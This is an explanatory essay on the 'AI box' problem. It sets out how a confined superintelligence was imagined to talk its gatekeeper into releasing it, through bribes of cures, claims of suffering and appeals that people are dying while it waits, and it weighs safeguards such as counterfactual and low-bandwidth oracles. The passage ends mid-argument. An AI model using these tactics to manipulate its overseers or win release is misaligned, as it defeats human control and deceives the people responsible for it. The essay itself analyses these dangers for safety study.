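# The tactics a boxed AI was imagined to use on its gatekeeper

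## Why was the human guard thought to be the weak point of a boxed AI?

An AI box is a proposed safeguard for an artificial intelligence more capable than the people who build it. The builders run the AI on an isolated computer, with no network connection and no machinery to operate, so it can affect the outside world only by exchanging text with a human operator. The operator is called the gatekeeper because he or she can also let the AI out. An AI held this way is called a boxed AI, and one built only to answer questions is called an oracle.

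Between the 1990s and the 2010s, a small group of writers asked whether a box could contain a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, including persuasion. Several of them expected the gatekeeper to give way even if the hardware held. They were worried about release, the gatekeeper's knowing and voluntary decision to give the AI access to the outside world. Release in this sense doesn't include accidents, such as the gatekeeper plugging in the wrong cable, or escapes in which the AI breaks out through a bug in its software.

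### The case for a box, and the hole in it

People were thinking about how to control superhuman machines long before there was any system that might need it. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that an "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people had to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his writing on nanotechnology, had a plan that relied less on the machine being docile. According to Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Drexler agreed that superhuman machines were coming and posed a threat, but thought people could hold them with built-in rules or physical confinement, and then examine and use their results safely.

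Boxing an AI is appealing because people want a superintelligence for its answers, which are only text. They fear it acting on the world, and a sealed computer has no means of doing that. The builders also don't have to be certain of the AI's goals before they switch it on, because they can keep it sealed while they find out. Programmers already do much the same with suspicious software, running it on a machine where it can do no damage.

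A useful box cannot be completely shut. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer most closely associated with the subject, was still making this point decades after Drexler. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the companion website to his and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recalls the stock reply of about fifteen years earlier. The reply was that anyone can make an AI harmless by burying the computers under a dozen metres of concrete and letting nobody near them, but then it cures no cancers and invents nothing, so there was no reason to build it. Anyone who wants something from the AI has to leave an opening, and in the standard proposal a person is on the other side of it.

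In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed a perfect box, which left the AI able to affect the world only through its answers. They modelled the oracle as a system that picks whichever output on a list earns it the most reward. They also assumed that escape brings the highest reward available and that at least one output, labelled *e*, would eventually lead to the oracle's release, so the oracle chooses *e*. They said openly that they were assuming the worst, because nobody knew how powerful such systems might become or how easily answers could manipulate people. The model shows that with a secure box, escape depends on whether a message like *e* exists. It leaves open whether one exists for any real gatekeeper.

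### Vinge's prisoner

In a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored in March 1993, Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, explained why he thought such messages exist. He called confinement "intrinsically impractical" and asked readers to imagine being confined to a house, with only limited data access to masters outside who thought a million times more slowly than they did. He had "little doubt" that over years, by the prisoner's clock, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would "incidentally" set the prisoner free.

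If the prisoner thinks a million times faster than the masters, a year of the prisoner's thinking takes about 32 seconds of their time, and a decade of planning takes a little over five minutes. The prisoner could spend years on the next sentence while the guard makes a cup of coffee.

The prisoner in the story need not be cleverer than its guards. Vinge called this kind of mind "weak superhumanity", meaning a human-equivalent intellect that runs faster. "Strong superhumanity" would be a better mind as well as a faster one, though he admitted it was hard to say what that would be like. He also gave a strong reason to doubt that speed is enough when he asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast through a thousand years of a dog's life, would ever reach a human insight.

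Another difficulty, which Vinge did not take up, is that thinking faster gives the prisoner no extra time with its guards. If a guard needs one minute to type a reply, the prisoner waits almost two years for it. Human swindlers get good by trying their stories on many people and watching their faces, but the prisoner gets only as many tries as its slow guards allow. It can prepare each message very carefully, but only from what it already knows about people. How much it knows depends on the "limited data access", so Vinge's argument is much stronger for a prisoner with a library than for one without.

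### "Humans are not secure"

Vinge's masters seem to let the prisoner go without quite noticing. Nine years later, Yudkowsky (2002) considered a guard who knows what is at stake and has already decided not to release the AI. He was then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small organisation concerned with the arrival of superhuman AI. *AI-Box Experiments*, which he sent to a mailing list on 6 July 2002, presents a short dialogue between two unnamed people under the question "Does this conversation sound familiar?" The same dialogue opens his web page explaining the matter to a wider public.

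The first speaker suggests keeping the AI in sealed hardware, with one communications channel to the original programmers, until they are convinced it is safe. The second says this might hold an AI less intelligent than a human, but a "transhuman" one (Yudkowsky's term at the time for an AI beyond human level) would talk its way out no matter how much security surrounded the box: "Humans are not secure." The first speaker doesn't see how talk could make him do something he doesn't want to do. The second replies that the AI would make him want to. The first insists that he can always say no and can't imagine anything the AI could say to change that. The second then offers him ten dollars if he can hold out for two hours against a human playing the AI, which is how the AI-box game began.

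The idea that the guard was the weak point came from computer security. People who break into systems have long known that it can be easier to telephone an employee and ask for the password than to guess it. Getting past a security system by manipulating the people who run it is called social engineering. In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky gave the standard reply to boxing as "Humans are not secure systems". On this view, the gatekeeper is one more component of the box, and the only one that nobody can inspect or patch.

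The dialogue also shows a weakness in the plan itself. The programmers mean to keep the AI sealed only until they are convinced, so convincing them is the approved way out. When another member of the list asked what the game was supposed to prove, Yudkowsky said he was answering various people who had been saying they would build an AI and not let it out until it convinced them that it was Friendly, his term for an AI with benevolent goals. A guard under those instructions has to listen to the AI, and a safe AI will send him much the same messages as one that is good at seeming safe.

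The dialogue is a thin argument, though. The first speaker does reason badly when he goes from "I can't imagine it" to "it can't happen", since a weak chess player can't imagine the move that will beat him either. But the second speaker never names a single tactic, and he qualifies his strongest claim, that the AI could take over a human mind through a text-only terminal, with "probably". He may be right, but understanding how a gatekeeper might actually give in requires looking at what other writers, and Yudkowsky himself elsewhere, imagined an AI saying.

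Yudkowsky's point also differs from Vinge's, though people often confuse them, according to the website of If Anyone Builds It. Suppose a boxed AI may talk only to a woman called Alice, who carries out its instructions for building a new technology that no human understands. Even if Alice is incorruptible and never considers opening the box, the AI can still act through her, because she cannot tell what she is building. Vinge's "helpful advice" looks like a case of this kind, and willpower would not protect Alice from instructions she does not understand. Bribes, pleas and threats are different because they succeed only if the gatekeeper decides to give in, and a person can refuse.

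### What followed for the box

Critics disagreed about whether boxing could still be useful. Vinge thought it hopeless. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, proposed a protocol for tighter confinement in *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011), which he said might delay the harm while people got some benefit from the machine. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, at Oxford, concluded in *Thinking inside the box* (2012) that an oracle might generally be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. In the abstract of *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong called oracles "strictly safer" than general AIs, but also warned that their users were still vulnerable to traps and social engineering, or could come to depend on them.

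If the gatekeeper is the weak point, one response is to stop relying on his judgement, and Armstrong and O'Rourke worked out two ways to do so. One of them, the counterfactual oracle, answers as if nobody will ever read what it writes. Usually the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero before they read its answer. With some small probability, an "erasure" instead hides the answer from everybody, and an automatic system later rewards the oracle according to how accurate the answer proved. The oracle would therefore gain no reward by talking a reader into opening the box, since people read its answer only when the reward is already fixed at zero.

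Their low-bandwidth oracle has to choose from a short list of answers that its operators think harmless, in the extreme case "yes" and "no", which leaves little room for blackmail. They found that this restriction can still fail if the operators combine answers. Suppose the operators trust any five-bit message but need ten bits to choose among 1,024 possible answers. If they ask two oracles for five bits each, the two halves could be dangerous together, even though each is harmless alone.

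These ingenious designs give up most of what people wanted from a boxed superintelligence. The counterfactual oracle can write at length, but only in answer to questions that the automatic system can score, and the low-bandwidth oracle can hardly write at all. Both also depend on the AI caring about the reward its designers specified and about nothing beyond the current round. Anyone who wants to discuss a problem with the AI still needs a gatekeeper.

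### Who was writing, and what they had in mind

The classical discussion runs for about a quarter of a century. Vinge wrote in 1993 and Yudkowsky from 2002. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers brought the problem to an academic audience as the "leakproof" singularity, the problem Yampolskiy's protocol addressed. By 2012 the vocabulary was settled enough that *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (Yampolskiy 2012) listed "AI-Box" among its keywords. The Oxford paper on oracles came out the same year, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* followed in 2014. The physicist Max Tegmark retold the escape story for general readers in *Life 3.0* in 2017, the year of Armstrong and O'Rourke's paper.

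For most of that time nobody had a conversational AI worth guarding, and the boxed AI these writers imagined was unlike the conversational AIs that came later. It was a planner that had a goal, worked out that it could pursue the goal better from outside, and chose its words to that end. Developers train the kind of language model in public use since 2022 first to continue text that people wrote, and then to behave as an assistant. Such a model has absorbed a vast amount of human pleading, bargaining and flattery before its first conversation, so it does not need Vinge's years of solitary thought to learn how people persuade each other. But nothing in that training guarantees the steady wish to get out that the classical writers took for granted.

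AI companies mostly don't box their systems. They connect them to the internet and to their customers' email, and *If Anyone Builds It* calls the idea that they would keep an advanced AI sealed up "rather quaint". The old argument about the human guard may have contributed to this. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that Yudkowsky's game helped persuade the early AI-safety community that containment was a dead end. It also reports that RAND, an American think tank, has reopened the question.

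### The tactics, and three tests for them

Armstrong and O'Rourke listed "social manipulation, feigning benevolence, blackmail, bribery" as tactics an oracle might try. They added that its answers might subtly change the world in a way that led to its release, so that the gatekeeper would help free it without being asked. Other writers suggested that the AI might argue that its captivity is wrong, threaten to simulate the gatekeeper and torture the copies, or spend weeks befriending the gatekeeper. Some supposed that it might find an argument no human could resist.

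These tactics require very different abilities, so it helps to test each one by asking whether the AI can say what the tactic requires, whether it can get the guard to believe it, and whether it can make good on it. These three tests are not part of the classical literature, which mostly assumed an AI that would pass all of them.

Any chatbot, or even a ten-line program, can tell a gatekeeper "I have a cure" for a disease the gatekeeper cares about. Getting the gatekeeper to believe it is harder. A gatekeeper with medical training will ask how the treatment works and what the evidence is, and a fluent invention that satisfies a layman may not stand up to those questions. Reputation matters as well as eloquence, since a machine that has already solved several problems nobody else could solve will have its next claim taken seriously before it gives any evidence. Supplying the cure is harder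 still, because the treatment has to work in patients, and skill with words doesn't help with that.

An AI can pass the second test and fail the third, as a successful swindler does. It can also fail the second while offering a real cure, if the gatekeeper assumes that anything it offers is a trap. Yudkowsky had to address this in the rules of his game, because no human player can produce a cure for cancer. If the gatekeeper demands one and the AI's player says "here's a cure for cancer", both must treat it as real, but the gatekeeper may still refuse to open the box.

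## Could the AI buy its release with cures, wealth or a better world?

Bribery is the simplest of these tactics. The AI offers the gatekeeper something he wants in exchange for release. This could be a private reward, such as money, perfect health or immortality, or a public good, such as an end to disease, poverty or death.

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, the companion to the Oxford paper *Thinking inside the box*, warns that an advanced oracle "can literally offer us the world". That world could be free of poverty, hunger, war, disease and death, and the offer could include any personal trinkets we might want. Even genuine altruism would not protect a gatekeeper from this temptation. The AI could also work out each person's weaknesses and argue that releasing it was both moral and profitable.

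### Why an honest gatekeeper might still take the bribe

Organisations have long guarded against private bribes by vetting their staff, paying them well, watching for unexplained wealth and requiring two people to open the vault. A gatekeeper who accepts a bribe to free the AI also has to hide the deal from his colleagues. The AI is poorly placed to bribe him because it has no money. From inside the box it can give him only text, such as a share tip or the recipe for a drug, and it can only promise anything else.

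These precautions do little against an offer to benefit the public. An employer who turns away greedy applicants and hires people who care deeply about strangers ends up with the people who will find it hardest to turn down a cure for malaria. Since they have no reason to be ashamed of wanting the cure, they can argue openly to their colleagues for accepting the offer. The AI can also turn the bribe into a moral argument by pointing out that people are dying while they hesitate.

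Still, an altruist has more to fear than a selfish gatekeeper who risks his own life for a fortune, because if the AI is hostile, the altruist loses everyone he hoped to cure. Let *p* be the probability he assigns to the AI keeping its promise and doing no harm, *G* the value of the gift, and *L* the loss if the AI is hostile. Release is worth the risk only if *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*. If he thinks the catastrophe would be a hundred times as bad as the gift is good, *p* has to be above 100/101, or about 99%. The AI can lower that threshold by promising more, but a liar can make a big promise as easily as a small one, so a careful gatekeeper would trust it less as the offer grew.

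The calculation changes for someone with little left to lose. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) repeats an example from the economist James Miller. A person close to death, because he is ill or on the losing side of a war, might free even an AI he thought dangerous. This would be rational if he valued his own survival above all and preferred a small chance of rescue to near-certain death. In the formula, *L* is then close to zero, so a tiny *p* is enough. By this reasoning, a project should worry more about a gatekeeper who is terminally ill than about one who wants luxuries.

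Rival projects have a similar effect. Miller expected companies as well as nations to race for advanced AI, with each developer reasoning that if it did not take a risk, somebody else would take it first. Suppose the gift is worth 1 to the gatekeeper and the catastrophe −100. He is 95% sure that his own AI is safe and 80% sure that a rival's is, and he thinks there is an even chance that the rival will free its AI if he refuses. Releasing his own AI has an expected value of 0.95 − 5, or about −4. Refusing has an expected value of half of (0.8 − 20), or about −10. Release now looks less bad than refusal, although he would have refused if there were no rival.

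The result depends on the gatekeeper believing that his own AI is safer than the rival's and that, once free, it would stop the rival's from doing harm. If he thinks both AIs are equally risky, at 95%, refusing is the better choice, at about −2. But most projects will be inclined to think their own AI is safer, and the boxed AI has a strong incentive to agree.

### Who pays first?

If the AI offers a cure in exchange for its release, neither side has a reason to keep its promise once the other has delivered. The gatekeeper could take the cure and leave the box closed, or the AI could leave the box and withhold the cure. People who distrust each other usually solve this problem with a contract, but no court could enforce one against a superintelligence that had been released.

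The AI could hand over cures one at a time, holding back the best. By the third cure, the gatekeeper has good evidence that the AI can do what it claims. He has much less evidence about what it will do once free, because an honest AI and a patient dishonest one would both hand over the early cures.

They could also leave a sealed recipe with a third party, who would open it after the release. The gatekeeper could then be sure of receiving something, though nobody could test the recipe without opening it. Even if the recipe were genuine, the larger danger would remain, because the AI could deliver the cure and then seize power without breaking the bargain.

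A bribe also requires the AI to hold something back, because an oracle that hands over the cure when asked has nothing left to offer. But refusing to answer until it is freed would show its operators that it wants to get out, and they could switch it off. The AI would do better to claim that it cannot finish the cure from inside the box because it needs a laboratory or access to patients' records. That might well be true, and the gatekeeper would have trouble checking.

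A gatekeeper who accepts what the AI offers and keeps the box shut may still not have won. Vinge's prisoner got out through "helpful advice", and *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warns of brilliant technology with undetectable "poison pills" inside it. An AI that could escape through its gift would gladly hand it over before being released. Even a genuine cure does no good until patients take it, and by then the AI has changed something outside the box.

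### Gifts that people can check

One reply is to accept only gifts that people can check before using them, without relying on the AI's claims. A proof that takes years to find may take only an afternoon to check. Engineers can run a small device, such as a new kind of pump, in a sealed room, then switch it off and take it apart.

Yampolskiy's confinement protocol relies on "safe questions", which a human could in principle answer without a superintelligence's help. As Sotala and Yampolskiy explain it, a researcher with two possible cures for cancer might ask the AI which to pursue first. The AI designed neither treatment, so it can't hide anything in them, and the worst it can do is send her to the weaker one first. But an AI limited to safe questions can only save people time, which is much less than the grand public bribe offers, since that promises things people could not find for themselves.

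*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* proposes spot checks. The operators ask only questions that they could solve themselves, given enough time, then pick perhaps a thousand of the AI's answers at random and test them exhaustively. Because they choose which answers to test after the AI has given them, it can't behave well only on those questions.

Finding no bad answers in a thousand random checks would be strong evidence that the AI usually tells the truth. If 0.3% of its answers were bad, the checks would miss all of them only about 5% of the time. But the checks would be poor protection against an AI that needs to deceive people only once. If it hides one harmful answer among 100,000, a thousand checks have a 1% chance of finding it.

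Checking also fails when the harm is slow or when nobody understands the gift, as with the technology Alice builds on the AI's instructions. A trial can show whether a drug shrinks tumours this year, but not what it will do to patients in thirty years. The most tempting offers are often the hardest to test, because a treatment for ageing would need decades of trials and a plan to end poverty might mean changing the whole economy at once.

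### What AI systems produced in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, AI companies had results that made an AI's promise of a scientific breakthrough easier to believe. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, from an unreleased model. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. The claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem in theoretical computer science.

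OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts less than 24 hours later, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated the central argument of one manuscript, and two others depended on it. OpenAI also revised fourteen more, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Accounts differ on who found the mistake. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's claim that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

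Proofs ought to be the easiest gifts to check, but only about 42% of the main results came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of an argument. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* adds that a Lean check helps establish that a proof is logically consistent, but not that the result is new or important. People also have to examine the assumptions, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* notes, because a flawless proof is little use if it proves something slightly different from what its readers think.

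Mathematicians still have a great deal to read. Infobae reported that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven of them relevant and only one verified in Lean. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to prove correct or fixable, but thought some of the proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. A gatekeeper whose AI offered him hundreds of inventions a week would also have too few competent readers, and would be under pressure to trust inventions that nobody had checked.

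The published results also don't reliably show what the model could do next, which a gatekeeper would want to know before accepting a promise. Sutherland argued that OpenAI should publish the problems its model failed to solve, which number in the thousands by the company's count. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating this claim as unverified until outsiders can use the model and repeat the work.

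It can be hard to tell how much of a discovery belongs to the AI. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Infobae reported that two mathematicians working on it, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that the company had gained access to their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied it.

A milder dispute followed Anthropic's claim on 23 September that its model Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, reported by Reuters in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* (2026). A group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to the New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If so, the episode is better evidence that Claude is a useful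 collaborator than that an AI alone in a box could produce a cure that no human group was close to finding.

An AI can now fulfill part of a grand scientific promise, at least in mathematics. But neither company had to give its model access or freedom in exchange for the results. Their staff set problems and the models worked on them, as an oracle should. The classical bribe requires an AI that has the answer, knows that people want it and withholds it.

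### People who would open the box without a bribe

An AI's owners may free it for their own reasons. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought that oracles, which only answer questions, were unlikely to stay that way for long, because an AI that acts on its own is more useful. They pointed to high-frequency trading, where programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. A firm that made its program wait for human approval would lose to firms that didn't.

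They saw the same pressure in warfare. The US military wanted to move from having a human "in the loop", who must order each potentially lethal action, to having one "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene. Operators of some missile-defence systems could already override the computer's plan, much as a gatekeeper can refuse the AI, but they had only seconds to decide.

Kaj Sotala, who wrote that survey with Yampolskiy while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, extended the argument to ordinary business in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016). He argued that a company whose competitors let AI run their operations will have to do the same or fall behind. Large, established firms may hold back because a malfunction could cost them so much, but their caution gives start-ups an opening. Knight Capital, a trading firm, lost $440 million in 2012 through a software glitch. Sotala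 took the willingness to trust algorithms with such sums as a sign that some companies would accept big risks for big enough profits.

He also thought people might free an AI because they believed it was safe or had come to see it as something like their child. A cautious team could successfully box its own AI and still achieve little if even one other team later built an AI and freed it on purpose.

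An AI that its owners release for profit may also start with more power than one that escapes. An escaped AI would have to gather money and computers while its creators hunted for it. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, suggested that owners might instead put an AI in charge of a major corporation and let it use the corporation's resources as it liked.

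Sotala expected these pressures to begin while AI was still narrow and to grow as it became more general. The market for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools, has developed roughly that way. An agent that writes software is much less useful if it can't read the customer's files and run programs, so customers routinely give it that access without the agent having to ask or offer a cure in exchange.

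This differs from the release that the classical writers imagined, in which a gatekeeper makes one decision that he may never be able to reverse. Customers usually grant an agent particular permissions, which they can withdraw, and the systems are well short of superintelligence. But a company that adds permissions one at a time could end up giving an AI most of what it would have gained by leaving a box, without anyone considering whether that was wise.

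Even an AI that never leaves the box could end up in charge. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite an older worry about APACHE, an expert system that advised doctors. As the profession came to trust it, doctors might follow its recommendations automatically and find them increasingly hard to challenge, until the system was in effect making the clinical decisions. Following its advice would also protect them from blame if something went wrong. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes an extreme case, in which an oracle is so important to the economy that nobody dares to turn it off, whatever it does.

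## Could it argue that keeping it confined is wrong?

A gatekeeper who turns down every gift may still come to think that keeping the AI confined is wrong. In a moral appeal, the AI exploits that worry by telling him he has a duty to let it out, without offering him anything for himself.

*AI-Box Experiment*, a web page about Yudkowsky's game, lists several such appeals that the person playing the AI can make. The AI can say that it is a sentient being locked up for a crime it has not committed, that it is in pain, afraid or dying, or that it could be saving lives outside. It can also say that somebody else, perhaps a foreign country, will sooner or later build and release another AI, so the gatekeeper had better free the one he knows. The page gives no sources for the list, so it is poor evidence of what anybody said in a particular game.

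Any chatbot can say these things. What the gatekeeper has to believe before he acts on them varies a good deal.

### A prisoner that has committed no crime

The AI's claim to be suffering is troubling because it might be true. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom accepted this in their 2012 paper on oracles, *Thinking inside the box*. They granted that confining a being able to suffer could be wrong, but called a set period of confinement the lesser evil.

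The case for confining an AI is much like the usual case for quarantine. Port officials who hold a ship's passengers for two weeks do so because nobody can yet tell who is carrying the disease, and a mistake could kill many people. They aren't accusing the passengers of anything, and most of them may be healthy. Similarly, a gatekeeper may be right to hold an AI even if it is as innocent as it claims.

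A society that quarantines people also takes on obligations to them. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman suggested, very tentatively, that the same may be true of AIs. Society might owe compensation even to a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with what its makers intended, for the restrictions that public safety requires. The compensation could come after the danger had passed. If the builders had saved a copy of the AI's state, they could revive it then and treat it well.

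However, even a short confinement may feel long to the AI. Bostrom and Shulman hold that subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation. Vinge's prisoner thinks a million times faster than its guards, so thirty days of quarantine would last about 82,000 years for it. Confining it for that long would be terrible if it were miserable.

But unlike a port official, the operators can pause the program, run it more slowly or change whatever is distressing it without opening the box. A gatekeeper who takes the plea seriously can ask the AI what hurts and try to stop it. If the AI refuses every remedy except release, the gatekeeper has reason to be suspicious, though an AI that suffered from captivity itself would refuse them too.

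Confining the AI for a set period also leaves open how that period should end. If the project fixes a release date in advance, a hostile AI only has to behave until then. But if release depends on what the operators learn, they may never learn enough to end the confinement.

The hardest case for the gatekeeper is an AI that is telling the truth. He could be right that it is conscious, that it is suffering and that it has done nothing to deserve it, and still make a catastrophic mistake by letting it out. A tiger that suffers in a small cage is still dangerous when released. He can't infer an AI's plans from its capacity for pain, and an AI with a grievance against its captors may be more dangerous than one without.

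In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025), 59% of a representative sample of US adults agreed that AIs with subjective experience, the capacity to perceive and feel, were more dangerous to humanity than AIs without it, and 14% disagreed.

Even so, this appeal can move someone whom a bribe would not. A gatekeeper who frees the AI because he believes it is suffering has taken no bribe to be ashamed of. He can believe that his colleagues are wrong to confine it and that people will later admire him for disobeying them.

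### What a plea is worth as evidence

A guard has good reason to believe a human prisoner who says "I'm in pain", because the prisoner has a body like the guard's and the guard knows what pain makes people say. A language model's words are much weaker evidence. The human writing it learned from includes prisoners' letters, memoirs of slavery and decades of science fiction in which machines beg for their lives, so it can produce a moving plea whether or not it feels anything.

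Suppose a gatekeeper thinks there is a 5% chance that his AI can suffer. He expects an AI that suffers to plead for its freedom in 90% of conversations about the box, and an AI that feels nothing but has read the same books to do so in 80%. Hearing the plea should then raise his estimate from 5% to about 5.6%. If he expected an unfeeling AI to plead in just 1% of conversations, the same plea should raise his estimate to about 83%. A description of pain would therefore be much stronger evidence of suffering if it came from an AI that had never read about pain.

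People can also get a model to talk about its own end or its own mind more or less on demand. According to Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), OpenAI had the outgoing model, GPT-4o, write its own eulogy during the GPT-5 launch demonstration in August 2025. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026), experimenters got models to claim to be conscious. Their tests included asking models to rate, from 0 to 10, whether they were conscious.

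An AI's denial that it has feelings is no more reliable than a claim to have them, because a developer can train a model to deny having feelings whether or not it has them. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (Caviola, 2025) raises the possibility that designers could build sentient AIs that suppress their true desires and can't express them.

So the weakness of the evidence doesn't prove the sceptics right. Bostrom and Shulman wrote that it is "not obvious" whether present or near-term AIs are to some degree conscious. They argued that an AI's creators have a duty to consider its welfare if it meets the thresholds for moral status. They also noted that, on some theories, a being's potential adds to its moral status. An AI that is already fully developed but confined to a limited virtual world may have more of this kind of potential than one that would first need far more computing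 power. On those theories, the boxed superintelligence of the classical stories would have an unusually strong claim to consideration.

People who disagree about AI welfare often disagree about which mistake would be worse. Caviola points out that sentient AIs could one day number in the billions or trillions, so ignoring their suffering could be worse than everything people have inflicted on others so far. He also warns that a misaligned AI could persuade people that it was sentient to gain freedom and power, and that people who believed it might oppose safety measures as a kind of brainwashing. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, has called research on AI welfare "premature, and frankly dangerous".

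A gatekeeper doesn't have to decide who is right. If he improves the AI's conditions and it turns out to feel nothing, he has wasted some effort, but if he lets it out and is wrong about its goals, he may not get a chance to correct the mistake.

### Who already believes it

For years, chatbots have been convincing people that they have feelings. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, claimed that the company's language model LaMDA had developed subjective experience. Dreksler and colleagues recall that some commentators dismissed the claim as premature and others thought it a distraction from more pressing risks. Lemoine's case shows that technical knowledge doesn't reliably protect a gatekeeper from this appeal.

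Lemoine's view was unusual, though. Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. The median adult put the chance that AI systems already had subjective experience at 5%, and the median researcher at 1%. The averages were higher, at about 16% and 12%, because some people in each group gave much larger numbers. The median estimate of the chance that AI systems would have subjective experience by 2100 was 60% among the public and 70% among the researchers.

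In one survey Caviola reports, two-thirds of respondents gave ChatGPT at least some chance of being conscious, but their median rating was only 16 out of 100. He also describes a result that comes close to a direct test of the boxed AI's plea, in which people's average rating of an AI's sentience rose only from 9.5 to 15.1 when the AI claimed to be sentient.

Most people would also need much more persuading before they acted. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, the median adult wanted to be 67% confident that an AI had subjective experience before giving it any moral consideration, and the median researcher wanted to be 65% confident. Even for AIs they were confident had such experience, both groups gave the least support to granting autonomy, civil and political rights, or rights to computing resources.

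These figures suggest that merely claiming to suffer would fail with most gatekeepers, at least when they had known the AI only briefly. But an AI needs to persuade only its own gatekeeper, who could be much more willing than average to believe it. A project could choose sceptical gatekeepers, but they would be likely to ignore real suffering.

Surveys may also be inaccurate about what people believe. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) points out that someone can say "ChatGPT is conscious" without believing it. Others never say so outright but imply it when they say the chatbot cares about them. People's behavior when someone threatens to take a chatbot away may be better evidence of what they believe.

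### The campaign to save GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company brought the old model back as an option. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, whose title quotes one of the users' posts, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts from the nine days around the change. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. One user, who had named the chatbot Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

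The posts came from only 381 accounts, and Lai cautions that people exaggerate grief and outrage when they write for an audience. Many of the protesters were also defending their own rights rather than the model's. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

The campaign grew after that. Wu collected 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, and posting peaked around GPT-4o's final retirement from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Users made explicit demands in 27,560 of the posts, asking the company to account for its actions in about 46% of them and asking for access to the model in 42%.

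About 12% raised questions of rights and welfare. That category covers the rights of humans and users as well as AI, so presumably fewer defended the model's own welfare. The count is also provisional, because GPT-4o mini, a language model, sorted the posts, and Wu had not yet tested how reliably it classified the demands.

OpenAI gave in to demands to keep GPT-4o available in August, but not in February. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had restored the model because some paying users needed more time to move their work and liked its "conversational style and warmth". By the 2026 announcement, only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day. OpenAI did not mention the model's own interests when explaining either decision.

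These protesters wanted to keep a product in service, which is very different from wanting to free a superintelligence. But the operators of a box also need to be able to switch the AI off, and a public campaign could make that harder. Thousands of people were campaigning to keep 4o running, but Wu reports that a member of OpenAI's technical staff had posted, "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon." *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can influence its users until they actively oppose its retirement.

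Neither study of the posts contains any sign that GPT-4o set out to cause the protests. Users had become attached to it largely by talking and working with it over a long time. The episode is therefore weak evidence for the power of a moral argument, but better evidence that people will make the argument on an AI's behalf once they care about it.

### People are dying while you wait

An AI can make a strong case for release without claiming to have feelings. Around 170,000 people die every day. Suppose the AI says it could prevent half of those deaths if it were free. By that claim, 85,000 people die needlessly each day it stays in the box, or about two and a half million each month. The death toll is horrifying, and the gatekeeper can check it for himself.

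The AI might then ask the gatekeeper to compare the lives he could expect to lose and save by releasing it. Suppose he is 99% sure that it is benevolent and fears that otherwise it would kill all eight billion people alive. Releasing it would lose an expected 1% of eight billion, or 80 million lives. It would also save an expected 84,000 or so lives a day, which would make up for that loss in roughly two years and seven months. Refusing indefinitely therefore seems to sacrifice more people than it protects.

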